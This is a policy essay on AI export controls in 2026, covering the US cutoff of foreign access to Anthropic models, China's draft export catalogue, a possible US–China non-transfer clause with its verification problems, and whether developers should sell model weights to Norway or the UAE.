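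ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found that no Zhipu or DeepSeek model had exceeded the draft rules' limit of two trillion parameters by 20 October, but expected their next releases to do so. The draft exempts models that are already public, so companies can keep using current GLM and DeepSeek models, but the successors would probably need clearance. Substitutes may be scarce, since Chinese laboratories supply nearly all up-to-date open models, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*.

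Security is another drawback. According to a separate CNAS commentary (2026), the US Commerce Department's testing centre found that one DeepSeek model complied with all of its requests for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. The centre is part of a government that competes with China and may not be impartial, but a European company that builds a public chatbot on such a model would need to add its own safeguards.

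### Seek a binding promise

The EU has already asked the United States for assured access to advanced chips and models. This was the first request of its most senior digital official, Roberto Viola, when he went to Washington to sign the declaration of Pax Silica, an American scheme for an allied AI supply chain. Reiners reports that he returned without any guarantee. France had dropped its objections to joining after informal assurances that the EU would not have to copy American chip controls, for instance on ASML's machines. The EU thus protected its own exports but gave up a chance to bargain for access.

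Reiners thinks Europe's fear of an American "kill switch" is overblown. He argues that a government would not shut down its own most profitable companies to coerce its allies. He still recommends that Washington guarantee access, because the fear makes European buyers look elsewhere.

A guarantee would take almost no money or computing power. Its value depends on whether it would hold in an emergency like the one in June. The Commerce Department could withdraw an informal promise as quickly as it sent Anthropic the letter, and it would surely want an exception for national security. A promise written into law, like the 1958 change that let Washington share nuclear secrets with Britain, would be harder to withdraw. Leicht is more pessimistic than Reiners and writes that no ally can truly rely on American frontier AI under the current administration.

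### What the cutoff changed

Allies responded to the cutoff with diplomacy. Within days the G7 was discussing "trusted partners", and by the end of June Viola was asking for guarantees. Germany set up its AI task force the same month, and it began work on 2 July, according to mobiFlip's *Deutschland will zur KI-Nation werden* (2026). The timing suggests a link to the cutoff, but the government said the aim was to coordinate projects scattered across several ministries.

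Most of the spending plans predate the cutoff. By July 2025 the Commission had set aside €20 billion for gigafactories, and Germany was preparing to bid for one, as BusinessLIVE's *Germany plans major AI catch-up* (2025) reported. The Commission presented its package of laws on technological sovereignty in the first days of June, before the directive, when companies bidding to build the gigafactories were already threatening to pull out, according to Kaltheuner and Saari's *What Europe's AI Market Actually Looks Like* (2026). Well before that, *Get over your X*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, had described a hypothetical presidential order in November 2026 cutting foreigners off from American digital services. The cutoff gave supporters of these plans a real case to cite.

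The cutoff also cannot explain Ecosia's switch, since the supplier it left was French. The companies that lost Fable got it back after 18 days, too soon for most of them to move to another supplier. By contrast, Washington refused drones to Jordan and large computers to France for years.

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American economics think tank, predicted in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* that buyers would look for suppliers that Washington could not cut off. That may yet happen as contracts come up for renewal. But months after the cutoff, the Tübingen researcher observed that Claude and ChatGPT were becoming the standard tools in many European companies.

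## Do AI controls keep a balance of power, and could the United States and China agree on one?

The table compares two treaties that kept rivals from arming their allies with three AI restrictions from 2026.

| | Who is bound | What is barred | Are allies covered? | Is it mutual? | Parity or lead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Washington Naval Treaty, 1922** | Five naval powers | Passing any warship to another navy | Yes | Yes | Fixed shares, equal for the United States and Britain, smaller for the others |
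| **ABM Treaty, 1972** | United States and Soviet Union | Passing on long-range missile defences or their blueprints, or basing them abroad | Yes | Yes | Parity |
| **US chip rule, November 2026** | Chip suppliers and data centres worldwide | Unlicensed computing power above 12 million TPP for Chinese and other restricted companies; unlicensed shipments to five countries | Yes, in part | No | Lead |
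| **US directive, June 2026** | Anthropic | Unlicensed use of two models by foreigners | Yes, all of them | No | Lead, though the stated aim was narrower |
| **China's draft catalogue, October 2026** | Chinese exporters | Unlicensed export of the largest models' weights, code and know-how; any export of certain hacking tools | Yes, with easier terms for some partners | No | Neither, officially |

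### Limits and leads

The two treaties protected a distribution of strength that every party had accepted. American chip policy has had a different aim since September 2022. That month, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, abandoned the old goal of staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies and said the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The first chip controls followed three weeks later. BIS said that these controls and the 2023 rules restricted China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage".

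The November 2026 rule serves the same purpose. BIS wanted to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries, according to The Vanguard USA. Four days later, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

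The June directive is harder to classify. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was meant to keep hostile military-intelligence services away from two models, a goal a government might have whether it was ahead or behind. But the directive left all foreigners, friendly or hostile, without lawful access to them.

Beijing describes its draft as a safety measure. Its commerce ministry said outsiders could use AI tools that write malicious code against critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. That concern explains the proposed ban on exporting such tools, but not why a model might need a licence merely for ranking among the world's ten most used. Beijing has also used the catalogue as leverage before. It added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration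 threatened to ban TikTok unless the app sold its American business, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

The draft also favors one group of buyers. According to IT Home's copy of the ministry's answers, the ministry promises to ease technology exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China proposed in 2025. The Diffusion Rule's exempt tier was an earlier American version of the same idea.

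In a mutual limit, each side gains from the other's restraint. The United States scrapped battleships in 1922 and in return faced a smaller Japanese fleet than it otherwise would have. China gains nothing when its companies obey the American chip rule, so they look for ways round it, and Washington has to police data centres worldwide. Allies lose out too. The ABM Treaty made British and French missiles more useful, but a Thai company waiting for a chip licence gets no Chinese concession in return.

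Scholars who follow A. F. K. Organski's theory of power transitions think that major wars are most likely when a rising state catches up with the leading one. If they are right, a wide American lead might be safer than a balance of power. But the lead would have to stay wide, and the American lead in AI models is already far narrower than the lead in computing power.

The gap in computing power also makes a treaty like that of 1922 hard to imagine, because neither government would agree to freeze existing levels or to set equal ceilings. The naval powers roughly froze their existing fleets, and Japan accepted 60 per cent of the American tonnage, a share that many of its naval officers resented until Japan left the treaty. With an American advantage of seven to sixteen times, freezing AI computing power at late-2026 levels would give China 6 to 14 per cent of the American total. Equal ceilings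 at China's present level would require the United States to switch off 86 to 94 per cent of its own.

A non-transfer clause by itself avoids this problem. The Non-Proliferation Treaty never required the United States and China to hold equal numbers of warheads, and they never have. Two very unequal powers can both want to limit who else gets a weapon.

### A non-transfer clause for AI

A clause between the United States and China could read roughly as follows. The phrase "any recipient whatsoever" comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and "specially worked out" comes from the 1972 statement on missile-defence blueprints. The list of know-how follows China's draft, which ChinaTalk summarises.

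1. **Chips.** Neither party will supply AI chips to a third country beyond an agreed yearly total, measured in TPP. Chips that its companies own and run there count towards the total. Each party will notify the other of every shipment above an agreed size.
2. **Weights.** Neither party will pass the weights of a model above an agreed level of capability to any recipient whatsoever, or let anyone under its jurisdiction do so. Publishing weights counts as passing them on.
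3. **Hosted access.** Foreigners may use such a model over the internet if its weights stay on the party's own territory. The provider must know its business customers, block agreed dangerous uses and stop customers from collecting answers in bulk to train other models.
4. **Training know-how.** Neither party will give a third country source code, intermediate copies of a model, training methods or expert help specially worked out for building such a model. Scientists may still publish general research.

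The rule on chips sets a quota rather than a ban because hospitals, universities and shops use the same hardware as frontier laboratories. Counting chips that American companies run abroad serves the same purpose as the ABM Treaty's ban on foreign deployment. Without this counting, Washington could put a million chips in Japan, call them American, and hand them over in a crisis.

The two governments would struggle to agree on which models to cover. The threshold of 10^26 training operations, which both have used, would at first restrain only American developers. Developers could easily get around the parameter test in China's draft. The governments would probably need to test what models can do and to trust each other's testers.

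They also disagree about whether hosted access is an export. China's draft leaves it free, whereas Lutnick's June letter required a licence for it.

### What a rival could count

The clause would have to satisfy officials in both Washington and Beijing, but only those in Washington can ask Anthropic how many customers it has in Germany.

Chips are the easiest part to check from outside. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In it, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) judge that a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide because of its size and power use, and that intelligence services can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and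 think that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

How much a hidden site matters depends on what it can train. If an H100 achieves 40 per cent of its theoretical 10^15 operations a second, hidden chips would need these times to train a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 operations now:

| Hidden H100s | Now | A year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 290 days | 48 days | 8 days |
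| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 1.3 years | 80 days |
| 100 | 79 years | 13 years | 2.2 years |

The later columns assume that algorithms become six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold improvement, and at that rate the 1,000-chip site would need about 11 months after two years. Under either assumption, a count that can miss 1,000 chips is good enough now but will be poor in two years. The frontier will have advanced by then, so the hidden site's model would be outdated, but it would still be dangerous if it could break into a power grid's computers.

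Scher and colleagues propose a much lower limit for this reason. Their draft would require any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, or about 253,000 TPP, to be in a declared and monitored site. The November rule allows a data centre to provide restricted companies with up to about 47 times that much computing power without a licence.

If a developer exports a model's weights, a rival has almost nothing to count, because the few servers needed to run a copy look like any others from outside. The parties could watch for large data centres in allied countries, which an ally would need to serve the model to millions of people, but a defence ministry could run it for its own analysts without one.

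China could partly check hosted access by having a diplomat in Berlin open an account and see whether the service works. But the diplomat could not learn whether the German army had received a special version with fewer safeguards. To find that out, China would need the provider's customer records, which would also reveal what America's allies were using the models for.

People take know-how with them when they move. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier AI research, few enough for governments to enforce limits on the research itself through interviews and whistle-blowers. A rule against helping allies would be harder to enforce, since laboratories in California employ people from most allied countries, and some eventually go home. The parties would have to decide whether a French researcher's move from OpenAI to Paris counts as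 a transfer.

### Are open weights a transfer to everyone?

In practice, a ban on passing weights to "any recipient whatsoever" has to include publication. Otherwise, a government barred from sending a model to Poland could post it on a public website, where Poland could download it.

Publishing a model, however, affects the balance between the two rivals differently from an exclusive sale. If the United States gives a model to Japan alone, China faces a stronger Japan, whereas if an American company publishes it, China gets it too. China may benefit less than Japan if it is shorter of chips to run the model on, but nobody has secretly armed an ally against it. A ban meant only to preserve the balance between Washington and Beijing could therefore exempt publication. If the aim is to keep a dangerous ability from criminals and small hostile states, banning publication would have to take priority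 over restricting sales to Japan.

Such a ban would also affect the two countries very differently. The limit on weights would fall mostly on China, whose laboratories publish nearly all the leading open models and have won customers abroad by doing so, while the leading American laboratories mostly keep their best weights private. The limit on chips would fall almost entirely on the United States, because China exports few. That might make a trade possible, with each government giving up the form of transfer it does best. But each would be giving up its main way of attracting other countries to its technology. Washington could also check Beijing's promise on weights much more easily than Beijing could check American chip shipments, because anyone can see when a model is published.

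Neither side could recall earlier releases. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Many of these models have public weights, so the draft treaty would not stop people from using them, but it would ban any further training of them that takes more than 10^23 operations.

### Proposals with transfer rules

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, relies mostly on deterrence. They argue that a state that sees a rival about to dominate through AI will sabotage the rival's project, by cyberattack or, at worst, by attacking its data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They also want governments to track high-end chips much as they track enriched uranium,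 and to protect the weights of powerful models from theft.

These non-proliferation measures are mainly aimed at terrorists and rogue states. Washington and Beijing can share that aim without agreeing about Taiwan or parity, much as Washington and Moscow co-operated to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The measures would not stop an American company from selling to Germany. The deterrence half of the strategy is more awkward for allies, because the threat of sabotage only deters if a rival can find and reach the project. Every allied data centre with a copy of the weights would be another site the rival had to be able to reach, which would make its host a target.

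*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, drawing partly on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. A far more detailed 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, slightly less than DeepSeek used for V3. It would put the United States and China, each with a veto, in charge of a coalition of states.

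Its rules on transfers depend on whether the buyer has joined:

| Item | Buyer in a member state | Buyer outside |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumed approved, but tracked | Presumed denied |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Both Washington and Beijing must agree | Presumed denied |
| Rented computing power | Allowed on monitored chips | Allowed on monitored chips, though members could ban it later |

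Members would have to announce every movement of AI chips at least 14 days ahead, even within one country, and wait for the coalition's technical body to approve it. An American ally that joined could keep buying chips, while one that stayed out would face the same presumption of refusal as North Korea. The rule on equipment would be the hardest for allies to accept, because if the Netherlands and Japan were members, China could veto the sale of a Dutch chipmaking machine to a Japanese factory. Scher and colleagues are strict about equipment because a country could join, build factories and then leave, whereas chips wear out in a few years.

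They acknowledge that the agreement would give up the American lead, might leak sensitive information, and currently has no political backing. They accept these drawbacks because they think superintelligence could kill everyone. A government that does not share that fear has little reason to sign.

### Inspection can reveal too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that states seldom agree to limit arms, although doing so would save both sides money, because the monitoring needed to prove compliance may also reveal enough to endanger the monitored state. An inspector who confirms that a base holds only 50 missiles also learns where they are. If *a* is the least monitoring that would reassure the rival and *s* is the most the monitored state can safely allow, a deal is possible only when *a* ≤ *s*.

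Coe and Vaynman found this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers. Those three cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. Saddam Hussein had reason to worry, since it emerged in 1999 that American intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections to spy on his government. Case studies cannot rule out other causes, such as hostility, but the theory explains why the successful limits mostly covered what rivals could see from outside. The Washington Naval Treaty had no inspectors, and the superpowers checked the ABM Treaty mainly by satellite.

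AI widens the gap between *a* and *s*. A missile inspector who counts sealed canisters learns almost nothing about how to build a missile. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require a developer to report all the code and data for any training run above 10^22 operations, and American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in person. The code is a large part of a laboratory's advantage. The draft forbids inspectors to take away data and allows more automated checks at sensitive sites, but an inspector who is a good engineer could still remember the ideas in the code.

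A related obstacle is that civilian and military AI look alike. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that arms control is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses are difficult to tell apart and both sectors use it widely. Inspectors then have to look deep into the civilian economy. AI chips closely fit both conditions.

Several proposals try to lower *a*, so that inspectors can verify more while seeing less. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggests chips should occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they are training. Inspectors would later sample some chips, and the developer would have to show a training record that matched the fingerprints. The checks could run on computers that both sides trust, so the inspectors would never see the model. Scher and colleagues think secure monitoring built into chips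 would need another two to five years of development, and then more time to make or refit the chips.

A cruder method would suit exports to allies better. In 2025, training a model needed much faster connections between chips than running a finished one did. An exporter could therefore sell an ally chips with slow connections, and inspectors would check the cabling without looking at the code. The connections would have to be very slow, because the Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, whose connections Nvidia had already slowed.

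A clause restricting transfers needs less intrusive monitoring than a cap on training, because the parties have to check only what leaves each country. For chips, they would check shipping records and visit data centres in third countries, whose governments would have to consent. For model weights and know-how, no amount of inspection that the parties would tolerate would be enough to verify compliance.

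### What Trump and Xi agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at two summits in the autumn of 2026, but press accounts of neither summit mention a commitment about transferring chips, models or know-how to other countries.

In Washington in September, Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and agreed to open a channel for reporting incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Their public positions were far apart. Two days before the meeting, Trump had told the United Nations that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme to control AI". The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026) reported that Xi called on the two countries to use their respective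 strengths rather than guard against each other. Because China was under chip controls, Xi was also asking for them to be loosened.

They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. This went further than the November 2024 understanding, in which President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement concerns how the two countries' armed forces use AI, so either country could still give the same systems to an ally. Bessent added that American chip limits would stay, with Nvidia's H200 the best chip China could buy under licence.

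The next day Trump announced, without giving details, that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He also said that the government would not let American companies build data centres abroad. That would be a very large restriction on transfers to allies. It would resemble the ABM Treaty's ban on foreign deployment, but China would give nothing in return. The statement also contradicts his government's policy. The rule BIS had released four days earlier lets American companies fill data centres in Malaysia without a licence, and the July 2025 order promotes exports of complete AI systems.

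The only promise about proliferation made in Shenzhen concerned nuclear weapons. Trump, Xi and Putin declared that their countries would hold talks on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the weapons' spread, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The article also quotes Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, who thinks Washington wants to manage AI's risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Trump's remark that "whoever wins SI wins" supports that reading.

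Beijing sometimes restrains its own exporters to meet an American concern. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that in September the White House welcomed new Chinese export controls on two chemicals used to make fentanyl. Beijing could do the same with hacking tools. China's draft would ban exports of some of them and, according to Akin, require a licence for AI that helps to find software flaws. Washington cited the same kinds of ability as its reason for cutting off Anthropic's foreign users.

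The two governments could promise each other to keep such tools from third parties without allowing inspections. Each would rely on the other's self-interest, since a tool that escaped could be used against either of them. A promise limited to these tools would not cover general models with the same capabilities, but extending it to those models would deny them to allies who use them to repair their own software.

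## Should a developer be barred from selling to allies and client states?

Suppose Norway and the United Arab Emirates each ask an American developer for the weights of its best model. Norway is a democracy and a founding member of NATO. The UAE is a federation of hereditary monarchies that relies on the United States for advanced chips. Both governments want to run the model on sealed military networks, where the US government could not switch it off, and both promise not to pass it on.

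The request is realistic. Consensus Drift's *What "Sovereign AI" Means for U.S. AI Exports* reports that companies commenting on Washington's AI export programme raised the question of whether foreign customers get a model's weights or the vendor keeps them.

Under the Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a company based in Norway could have received the weights without a licence, while BIS would have refused a licence for an Emirati company by default. Harithas (2025) described the aim as keeping middle-tier countries at least a generation behind the frontier. Now that the rule is gone, an American developer could probably send the weights to either country unless officials blocked the transfer by letter.

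### A sale that nobody can undo

A supplier can end a buyer's hosted access but can't take back model weights the buyer already has. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) presents this as the serious argument for controls: "you can't un-export a capability once it has proliferated", and a government that waits for proof of danger may act too late.

How much this justifies depends on what the buyer loses by settling for hosted access. Let B be the yearly value of having the weights, and h the fraction of that value that hosted access provides. Let q be the chance that, within a year, the buyer turns hostile or loses its copy, and H the harm if that happens. The supplier can sell the weights now, or it can offer hosted access for a year and sell the weights only if nothing has gone wrong. Over two years the choices are worth

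sell now: B + (1 − q)B − qH

host first: hB + (1 − q)B

Selling now is better only if (1 − h)B > qH. With invented numbers, let B be 100 and q be 5 per cent:

| Share of the value that hosted access provides | Selling now is better only if the harm is below |
|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 200 |
| 50 per cent | 1,000 |
| None, because the supplier offers no access | 2,000 |

A good hosted service therefore makes it much easier to justify refusing the weights, because the buyer gives up little by waiting. But Norway would need the model most in a crisis, when a cable might fail or Washington might suspend the service. If half the model's value to Norway comes from using it in a crisis, and Norway expects to lose access then, hosting provides only half the model's value. Washington weakened its case for refusing its allies the weights when it cut off their access in June 2026.

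The calculation assumes that a year is long enough to find out whether a buyer is trustworthy. Iran bought its F-14s several years before its revolution, so a longer trial would be safer. But the weights lose value quickly. Chinese open-weight models trail the best American ones by only months, so Beijing would probably learn little from a copy that leaked from Oslo in its third year. A leak in the first months could do more damage, because the model could then find software flaws that nobody has yet repaired.

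Hoefer distinguishes two tests a government could apply. Under an incremental-risk test, officials restrict a model only if it adds materially to what an adversary can already get. Under a capability test, they restrict any model that has a dangerous ability, even if others already have that ability. Nearly every frontier model would be restricted under the capability test. The incremental-risk test suggests a bar that expires, so that a developer could sell a model's weights once anyone can download something equally capable. Officials would need up-to-date knowledge of what models everywhere can do, which Hoefer doubts the agencies have.

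A related worry is that every sale makes a later limit harder to agree on. Scher and colleagues want to restrict chip exports to countries outside their proposed treaty partly for this reason. A government with its own copy of a model's weights is one more party that a future agreement must persuade, and nobody could verify that it had deleted them. By contrast, when South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, inspectors could compare its uranium with its production records. The argument is weaker for weights than for chips, because a limit on training new models depends mainly on who has computing power. A copy of a 2026 model would give Norway little say over a model trained in 2028.

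### The authoritarian client

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group seize power without the soldiers, police officers and clerks it would once have needed. These people have sometimes stopped coups by refusing to take part, but a leader no longer needs their consent if AI systems can do their work. The danger grows when a few people have exclusive access to the most capable systems, or when the systems are loyal to one person.

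A government that holds the weights can retrain the model until it no longer refuses harmful requests and reserve the result for one ministry or one family. If the developer hosted the model instead, it would at least have a chance to notice.

The UAE's rulers already hold power, so the more likely danger there is that AI would make their rule harder to challenge. Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that autocracies have depended on skilled workers, who may demand political rights, and on armies, which may become rival centres of power. Automation could reduce their dependence on both.

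In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranks the actors he thinks most likely to abuse powerful AI: the Chinese Communist Party, then democracies that are competitive in AI, then non-democratic countries with large data centres, then AI companies, including his own. He worries less about the third group because these countries do not develop frontier models, though they could seize a data centre and use the AI inside it. Selling model weights to the UAE would give its government much of what it could gain by seizing a data centre.

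The UAE's record gives some reason for concern. In 2019 Reuters reported that former American intelligence staff had helped an Emirati hacking unit spy on activists and journalists. Three of them agreed in 2021 to pay nearly $1.7 million to avoid prosecution on charges that included breaking arms-export rules. OpenAI has worked with the Abu Dhabi group G42 on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE. The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* cites a single unnamed source who said the country wanted this version to reflect the monarchy's political line.

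Refusing the weights would do little to prevent mass surveillance, however. About 11 million people live in the UAE. Suppose that each produces 3,000 tokens, or word fragments, of messages and transcribed calls a day, which makes 33 billion in total. If a server with eight H100s reads 10,000 tokens a second, it gets through 864 million a day. The government would need

33 billion ÷ 864 million ≈ 38 servers,

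or roughly 300 chips, to read everything. In November 2025 Washington authorised G42 to buy up to 35,000 newer ones. The reading speed and the volume of messages are only illustrative, but even if the true requirement were ten times larger, it would be under a tenth of that order. An open-weight model could do much of the sorting. A bar on frontier weights would matter more for hacking, where the newest models can do things that older ones cannot.

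Some analysts argue for closer ties with the Gulf monarchies anyway. The Middle East Institute has published a call for Washington to treat them as trusted AI allies and approve their purchases faster, and CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* presents the Gulf deals as a way to build safeguards into the region's infrastructure and keep Chinese systems out. Their best evidence is Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in 2024. Microsoft got a board seat and G42 cut its ties with Huawei, as War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) describes. But that concession concerned Chinese equipment, so it isn't evidence that engagement improves how a government treats its critics. Microsoft also got it without giving Abu Dhabi the weights of a frontier model.

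The case for refusing the UAE the weights is therefore strong even if the country remains an ally, because if officials there misused the model, no independent court or elected parliament could make them stop.

### The democratic ally

Norway has such institutions, and it has more to fear from attackers. Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that hostile states and criminals will get near-frontier AI by stealing models, bypassing safeguards or downloading open weights, so a country that defends itself with weaker AI leaves itself less secure. Amodei likewise supports arming democracies with AI, "carefully and within limits", because he sees no other way for them to resist autocracies. His company sells AI to American and allied defence agencies, so it gains from that conclusion.

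According to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, the cybersecurity experts who protested against the June cutoff wrote that it had taken the best models away from defenders. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said that British hospitals had been piloting the model. But they were objecting to the loss of access, and none of these users needed the weights. A Norwegian hospital or power company could use a hosted model to find and repair flaws in its software.

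Needing to run a model on a military network with no internet connection is a better reason to ask for the weights. Norway could meet part of that need with a data centre on its own territory run by an American developer, which would keep working if someone cut an undersea cable. But only having the weights would protect Norway from an American order to shut the model down. A developer that sold them to a trustworthy ally would accept a risk of theft in return for that ally's independence.

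Democratic institutions may also protect the public less than they used to. Amodei warns that because AI tools need so few operators, a democratic government could use them to get round the safeguards that now stop its army or intelligence services from turning on citizens. To guard against this, a parliament would have to know that the model existed, who could use it and for what. Norway already has a parliamentary committee that oversees its intelligence services and could be given access to logs of the model's use.

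NATO membership is a poor test of which countries a developer should be allowed to sell to. Turkey has been a member since 1952, but it bought a Russian air-defence system, and in 2025 its police arrested the mayor of Istanbul, the president's main rival. A rule based on membership would allow sales to Turkey but not to Japan.

### Would refusal drive buyers away?

Opponents of a bar argue that refused customers will go to China. The Chinese option gives customers the model weights themselves, an advantage that American companies do not offer. DeepSeek released its V4 models with open weights in April 2026, the same month Anthropic restricted Mythos. ORF Middle East calls this contrast a Chinese counter-offer. Leicht told Axios (*The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026) that Chinese models would be "an attractive back-up" for some uses, but that no country was close enough to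 the United States in data centres or chips to make Washington reconsider.

War on the Rocks describes a similar effect in the Gulf. When American cloud companies faced possible extra checks on foreign customers, Huawei's data centres in Riyadh could offer simpler contracts and firmer schedules, and some buyers treated Chinese platforms as the practical first choice. But War on the Rocks found no documented wave of customers switching.

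This is a strong argument against refusing allies all access, but a weaker one against refusing them the weights. Norway is unlikely to trust a Chinese model with military planning, and the UAE would risk its supply of American chips by relying on Chinese systems for its most sensitive work. Both could use a hosted American model for most purposes and a downloaded Chinese one where they wanted independence. Washington would lose some influence over those uses, but far less than it lost over the use of drones in the Middle East, where it had refused to sell the drones themselves.

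### Who restrains the supplier?

Barring such sales also leaves the most powerful models in fewer hands. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider exclusive access dangerous anywhere, including in the country that leads in AI, and recommend sharing capabilities among several independent bodies. According to National Law Review, President Macron warned at the G7 summit in June that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would damage both the economies that build on American AI and the American companies.

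Washington has meanwhile sought more freedom in its own use of AI. According to Mondaq's *License To Model*, it proposed contract terms that would let it use the AI it buys for any lawful government purpose, including warfare, while it restricted foreign access to the best models. It also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for autonomous weapons. An ally could fairly ask why only the US government should have the full version.

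Selling the weights would be a limited remedy. A copy would let Norway keep using the system if access from the United States were shut off, but it would not stop an American president from misusing AI at home. Courts, Congress and the companies' own staff are better placed to prevent that misuse. Selling the weights to Abu Dhabi would only give a second government exclusive control of a powerful system.

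Allies could reduce the supplier's advantage more cheaply by testing models before release, as Britain's AI Security Institute does. They would know what the newest systems can do, and could warn others, without holding a copy that could be stolen.

### Between a sale and a ban

The UAE has already accepted a bargain of this kind for nuclear power. In its 2009 agreement with the United States, it promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory, because both processes can also make material for a bomb. It got access to American nuclear technology and fuel, and South Korean companies built it four reactors.

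Hosted access divides AI in a similar way. The buyer can use the model but not change or copy it. There are several other options between selling the weights and refusing everything:

| Option | Objection it meets | Objection it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Hosted access without weights** | The supplier can stop misuse, and the buyer cannot pass the model on | The buyer can lose the service in a crisis |
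| **Quotas on chips or use** | The buyer cannot train a frontier model or resell on a large scale | A small country's surveillance may fit within the quota |
| **Data centre abroad under supplier control** | The model keeps running if international links fail | The host could seize the site, and Washington could still shut it down |
| **Early access for defenders** | Allies can repair software before attackers have similar tools | The same skills can serve an attack, and other users get nothing |
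| **Revocable licence** | The supplier can respond if the buyer changes | The supplier cannot recover weights, and the buyer cannot plan on access |
| **Weaker version for export** | Allies get most ordinary uses with less risk of misuse | Attackers may have better tools than the allies do |

Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) warns that Washington may be moving towards the weaker-version option, with different countries getting different versions of the same model. The United States tried this with encryption in the 1990s, and the weakened browsers it allowed abroad protected foreign users badly. A version without hacking skills would make sense for the general public anywhere, but it would be of little use to Norway's cyber-defence agency, which would want the model for those skills.

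A developer can keep some control of a foreign data centre by operating it. G42 is building Stargate UAE, the first large cluster in Abu Dhabi, but OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, according to Gulf News' *Stargate UAE*. War on the Rocks proposes going further in Gulf deals by keeping the weights inside protected hardware, logging every use for American auditors to review, and writing "snapback" clauses into contracts. These clauses would automatically shrink the buyer's computing quota if a restricted vendor or person gained access, and restore it only after someone had verified the repair.

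These safeguards can fail. Careless handling of encryption keys could expose the model weights, and a local contractor could bring restricted equipment back in. A snapback would also idle machines that American companies had paid for, so those companies would lobby against using it. The site may also be vulnerable to attack. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain, as the Carnegie Endowment notes.

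Of these options, hosted access with checks on who uses it would suit the UAE best, with a data centre run by American operators for large volumes. Norway could have the same arrangement on better terms. Requiring the UAE to let American auditors read its logs would be reasonable, but Norway's logs would contain an ally's military questions, and Norwegian overseers could review them instead.

A host country can also bargain for guaranteed access. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Leicht described a trade in which a country builds data centres to ease the American laboratories' shortage of computing power, and in return gets access to frontier models at least as good as that of commercial customers in the United States. He thought the UAE had been in no position to ask for much, because it had struggled even to get permission to import the chips. Norway faces fewer such obstacles, but the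 American government can still override any guarantee to which it is not a party.

### A company's own rule

Developers can refuse customers without a law requiring it. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to organisations more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places where it does not offer its services, such as China. The rule applies wherever the customer operates, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore is excluded. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic explains that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or help intelligence agencies, and that they could use Anthropic's models to train their own.

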